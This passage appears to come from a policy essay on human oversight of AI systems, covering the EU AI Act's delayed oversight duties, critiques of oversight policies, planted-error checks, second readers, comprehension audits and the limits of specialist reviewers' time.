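These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a type and model was on the market before the relevant date, providers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change.

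The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people equally well. The European Union also weakened a separate duty covering ordinary users. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they must only take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Act therefore leans towards relying on specialists, since it requires competence from the people appointed to oversee high-risk systems but not from everyone who uses AI.

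### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, including an early draft of the AI Act. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can get around such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, such as a judge's freedom to depart from a risk score. But people often use this freedom badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

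The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it. They suggest that overseers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. In Green's view, these conditions either do little to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about bad algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

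The argument about false security is convincing, but the claim about people's abilities is too broad. Green's own survey mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. Much of the other evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer cannot look up when making the decision the way they could look up a citation. Senior radiology residents also chose correctly 89% of the time when the AI's risk estimate was badly wrong.

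Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight. They conclude, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that a morally responsible overseer with fitting intentions is generally suitable for reducing the risks of high-risk systems. This is compatible with much of Green's argument, because they describe an effective overseer, and Green doubts that the policies produce such people. Article 26 requires some of the conditions for effective oversight, but not the evidence that Green wants agencies to provide before they start.

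### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues agree that oversight of AI agents is failing, but they think developers and employers could do much more to support it. Their August 2026 paper proposes ways to do so but reports no new experiments. The table shows some of the proposals.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the AI's | The AI's answer has less influence on yours | Helped in one experiment on food decisions, with no measurable benefit for physicians in another |
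| Plant known errors | Employers learn who misses them | Researchers use the method in experiments, but its effect as a routine practice is less clear |
| Review a finished batch of work instead of every step | People can judge related changes together | An argument from earlier research |
| Practise regularly without AI | Experts keep their skills | Indirect, and the evidence that experts lose skills is mixed |
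| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | Employers notice when someone has stopped reviewing properly | A new, untested idea |

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise its actions. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Settling this would require following the same users over time.

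Having agents ask for fewer approvals may be the easiest change. Only 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's data appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that stopped only for those would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. People could then use the time saved to check those eight properly. The main drawback is that someone must decide in advance which actions matter, and several steps that look harmless can together cause harm.

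Employers should probably decide which AI actions need human approval based on how much harm an action could do, not how unsure the AI is. Having people review the AI's least confident judgements can help a little, but it misses confident errors, such as the unsafe robot instructions in the study by Shi and colleagues.

Planted errors could keep people alert during the reviews that remain. In airport security, software already inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, and screeners then find out whether they spotted them. This method suits baggage screening because screeners know what kinds of object to look for. AI errors take many more forms, so a reviewer who catches every planted false citation might still miss a flawed argument.

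Measuring one reviewer's catch rate can take months. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and sees one error a day that was planted to test them. After a month, or about 20 planted errors, the margin of error is still about 21 percentage points either way, so a ranking of reviewers would mostly reflect luck. After five months, the margin is about 10 points. The employer also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors that nobody catches, or the test will put mistakes into real work.

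Employers could also reward visible signs of checking, such as time spent on a review or the number of sources opened. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures can become targets, so people learn to improve their numbers without checking any better. In the experiment on silent defects, a bonus for extra checks would mostly have rewarded people who missed the defect. Rewards for catching planted errors avoid this problem. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets for the volume of output, which seems safer than paying for visible effort.

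### Second readers and central monitoring

A second person can catch errors that the first one missed. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. The exemption can cover the kind of work in which London police greatly overestimated how reliable the system's matches were.

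The benefit of having two readers depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each reader wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%. But suppose 20% of false matches are lookalikes who fool everybody, and each reader wrongly confirms one in eight of the rest. Each reader is still wrong 30% of the time, but both now confirm 21% of false matches.

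A second reader roughly doubles the work and can block correct results. If each reader confirms 95% of true matches, both will confirm only about 90%. Much of the benefit can also disappear if the readers work together. Adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because both people were watching the same aid. The second reader should therefore give a verdict before seeing the first reader's.

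Two people aren't always better than one person with AI. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancer than pairs of radiologists working in the standard way, and they did much less reading. An employer should compare the benefit of a second reader with other uses of that person's time.

Individual readers cannot detect some failures, as the sepsis model showed. Suppose an AI system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A doctor who learns the outcomes of 20 cases before the change and 20 after it would expect to see one error and then two, a difference that could easily be luck. A hospital that has experts recheck 400 cases from each period would expect to find 20 errors and then 40, which is very unlikely to be luck.

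Article 26 supports this kind of monitoring by requiring deployers to watch the system's operation and keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months may be too short for loans, because it can take years to learn whether a lending decision was right, so a careful lender would keep the logs longer. Central monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected many people, so it can't replace checks on individual decisions that could do serious harm.

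### Auditing whether people understand their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent expert chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team. The expert then questions the team at short notice for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use software to display the work but not to answer the questions.

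Team members must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They must also be familiar with the results, but they don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, so they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

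If the auditors choose work at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of work that would fail and n is the number of audits. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss one important system that nobody understands unless the auditors chose that system deliberately.

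Nobody has tested these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. The auditors would grade separately to see whether they agreed. If the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. Including some work that the team responsible had deliberately not read would help to show which was true.

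Each audit would also take about 45 hours of an expert's time, and the few people qualified to do it could otherwise be checking the work itself. A team that can explain a program may still be unable to find its defects. Asking the team to find a planted defect during the meeting would test both abilities.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, but the evidence that accountability has this effect is mixed.

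A team passes if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one member understands it. A single expert could therefore be enough, even if everyone else approved code they had not read. If that expert left, the others would have about two months to learn an important system before they had to stop building on it.

### How much a few specialists can check

Whether an organisation relies on one expert or ten, they have only so many hours. Naito expresses the limit as

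number of outputs × time per check ≤ reviewers' available time

In a hypothetical firm, 100 employees each delegate 20 pieces of work a day to AI. A proper check of each piece takes 12 minutes. The firm has ten able reviewers, who can each spend five hours a day checking. They catch 80% of the errors in the work they check. Together they can check 250 of the 2,000 pieces produced each day, or 12.5%.

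If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the firm has 100 errors to catch each day. This example assumes that ordinary users catch 20% of the errors in their own work if they spend three minutes on each output. It also assumes that the firm can identify the riskiest 250 outputs, which contain half of the errors, and that users catch the same share of errors inside and outside that group.

| Arrangement | Errors caught out of 100 |
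|---|---|
| Specialists properly check 250 random outputs | 10 |
| Specialists spend 1.5 minutes on each of the 2,000 outputs | about 18 |
| Users check their own work | 20 |
| Specialists properly check the 250 riskiest outputs | 40 |
| Users check first, then specialists check the 250 riskiest outputs | 52 |

Reviewers' ability alone does not help much here. Specialists who choose outputs at random catch half as many errors as ordinary users, who spend twice as much time in total. The specialists catch four times as many errors when they choose the right outputs. The firm should therefore care as much about how it selects work for review as about who reviews it.

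The second row is probably too optimistic for long documents, where a minute or two of checking may reveal nothing, because it uses the exponential formula from Huang and colleagues. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners given less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less often valid.

If the firm's AI output grows by 30% a year and it hires no more specialists, the share they can check will fall to 5.7% after three years. Naito suggests limiting how much material reaches reviewers, using a score based on features that a computer can count, such as pages and citations. In a simulation with assumed figures, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. Naito designed the scheme for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit material. A firm can more simply tell its own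 staff to delegate less.

### The case for and against specialist overseers

The best argument for specialist checkers is that, in experiments, very experienced radiologists and advanced programmers caught far more errors than beginners did. But the experiments compared individuals, not ways of organising work, so they only suggest that a firm would catch more errors by sending risky work to its best checkers.

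Specialists are also easier to test. Testing each of the ten reviewers in the example with 20 planted errors takes 200 errors, while testing all 100 users the same way takes 2,000. Specialists can be more independent too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee work if they benefit from its approval, a condition users can rarely meet because they usually want to finish the task.

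Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move from producing work to specifying and checking it, but they report that this shift is barely visible in data on jobs. Few employers seem to have reorganised work this way so far.

Work has to wait for the specialists, and managers may press them to approve it faster. Specialists who trained together may also share blind spots, in which case adding more of them helps little. The firm depends heavily on each one. If three of the ten leave, the share of outputs the team can check falls from 12.5% to under 9%, and replacing them could take years if nobody else has practised.

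Specialists may also know less than the user about what the work is for. A lawyer who asked for a contract knows that the client refused a clause last week, while an expert reviewer might consider that clause normal. In Anthropic's coding data, understanding the task mattered more than having a software job. Moving all the checking to technical experts would waste what users know about the task.

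The most worrying drawback of relying on specialists is that everyone else may stop checking. The students in Skitka's study followed more wrong instructions if they felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility, and users may react in the same way to a specialist. In the example, the firm catches 52 errors if users keep checking but only 40 if they leave checking to the specialists. At Sullivan & Cromwell, earlier checks failed and a separate review of the citations did not catch the errors either.

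A firm could reduce this risk by making users responsible for particular checks, such as whether the output answers the right question and whether its sources exist. Specialists would then look for errors that take expert knowledge to find. To see whether users were still doing their checks, the firm could plant errors in their drafts that those checks should catch.
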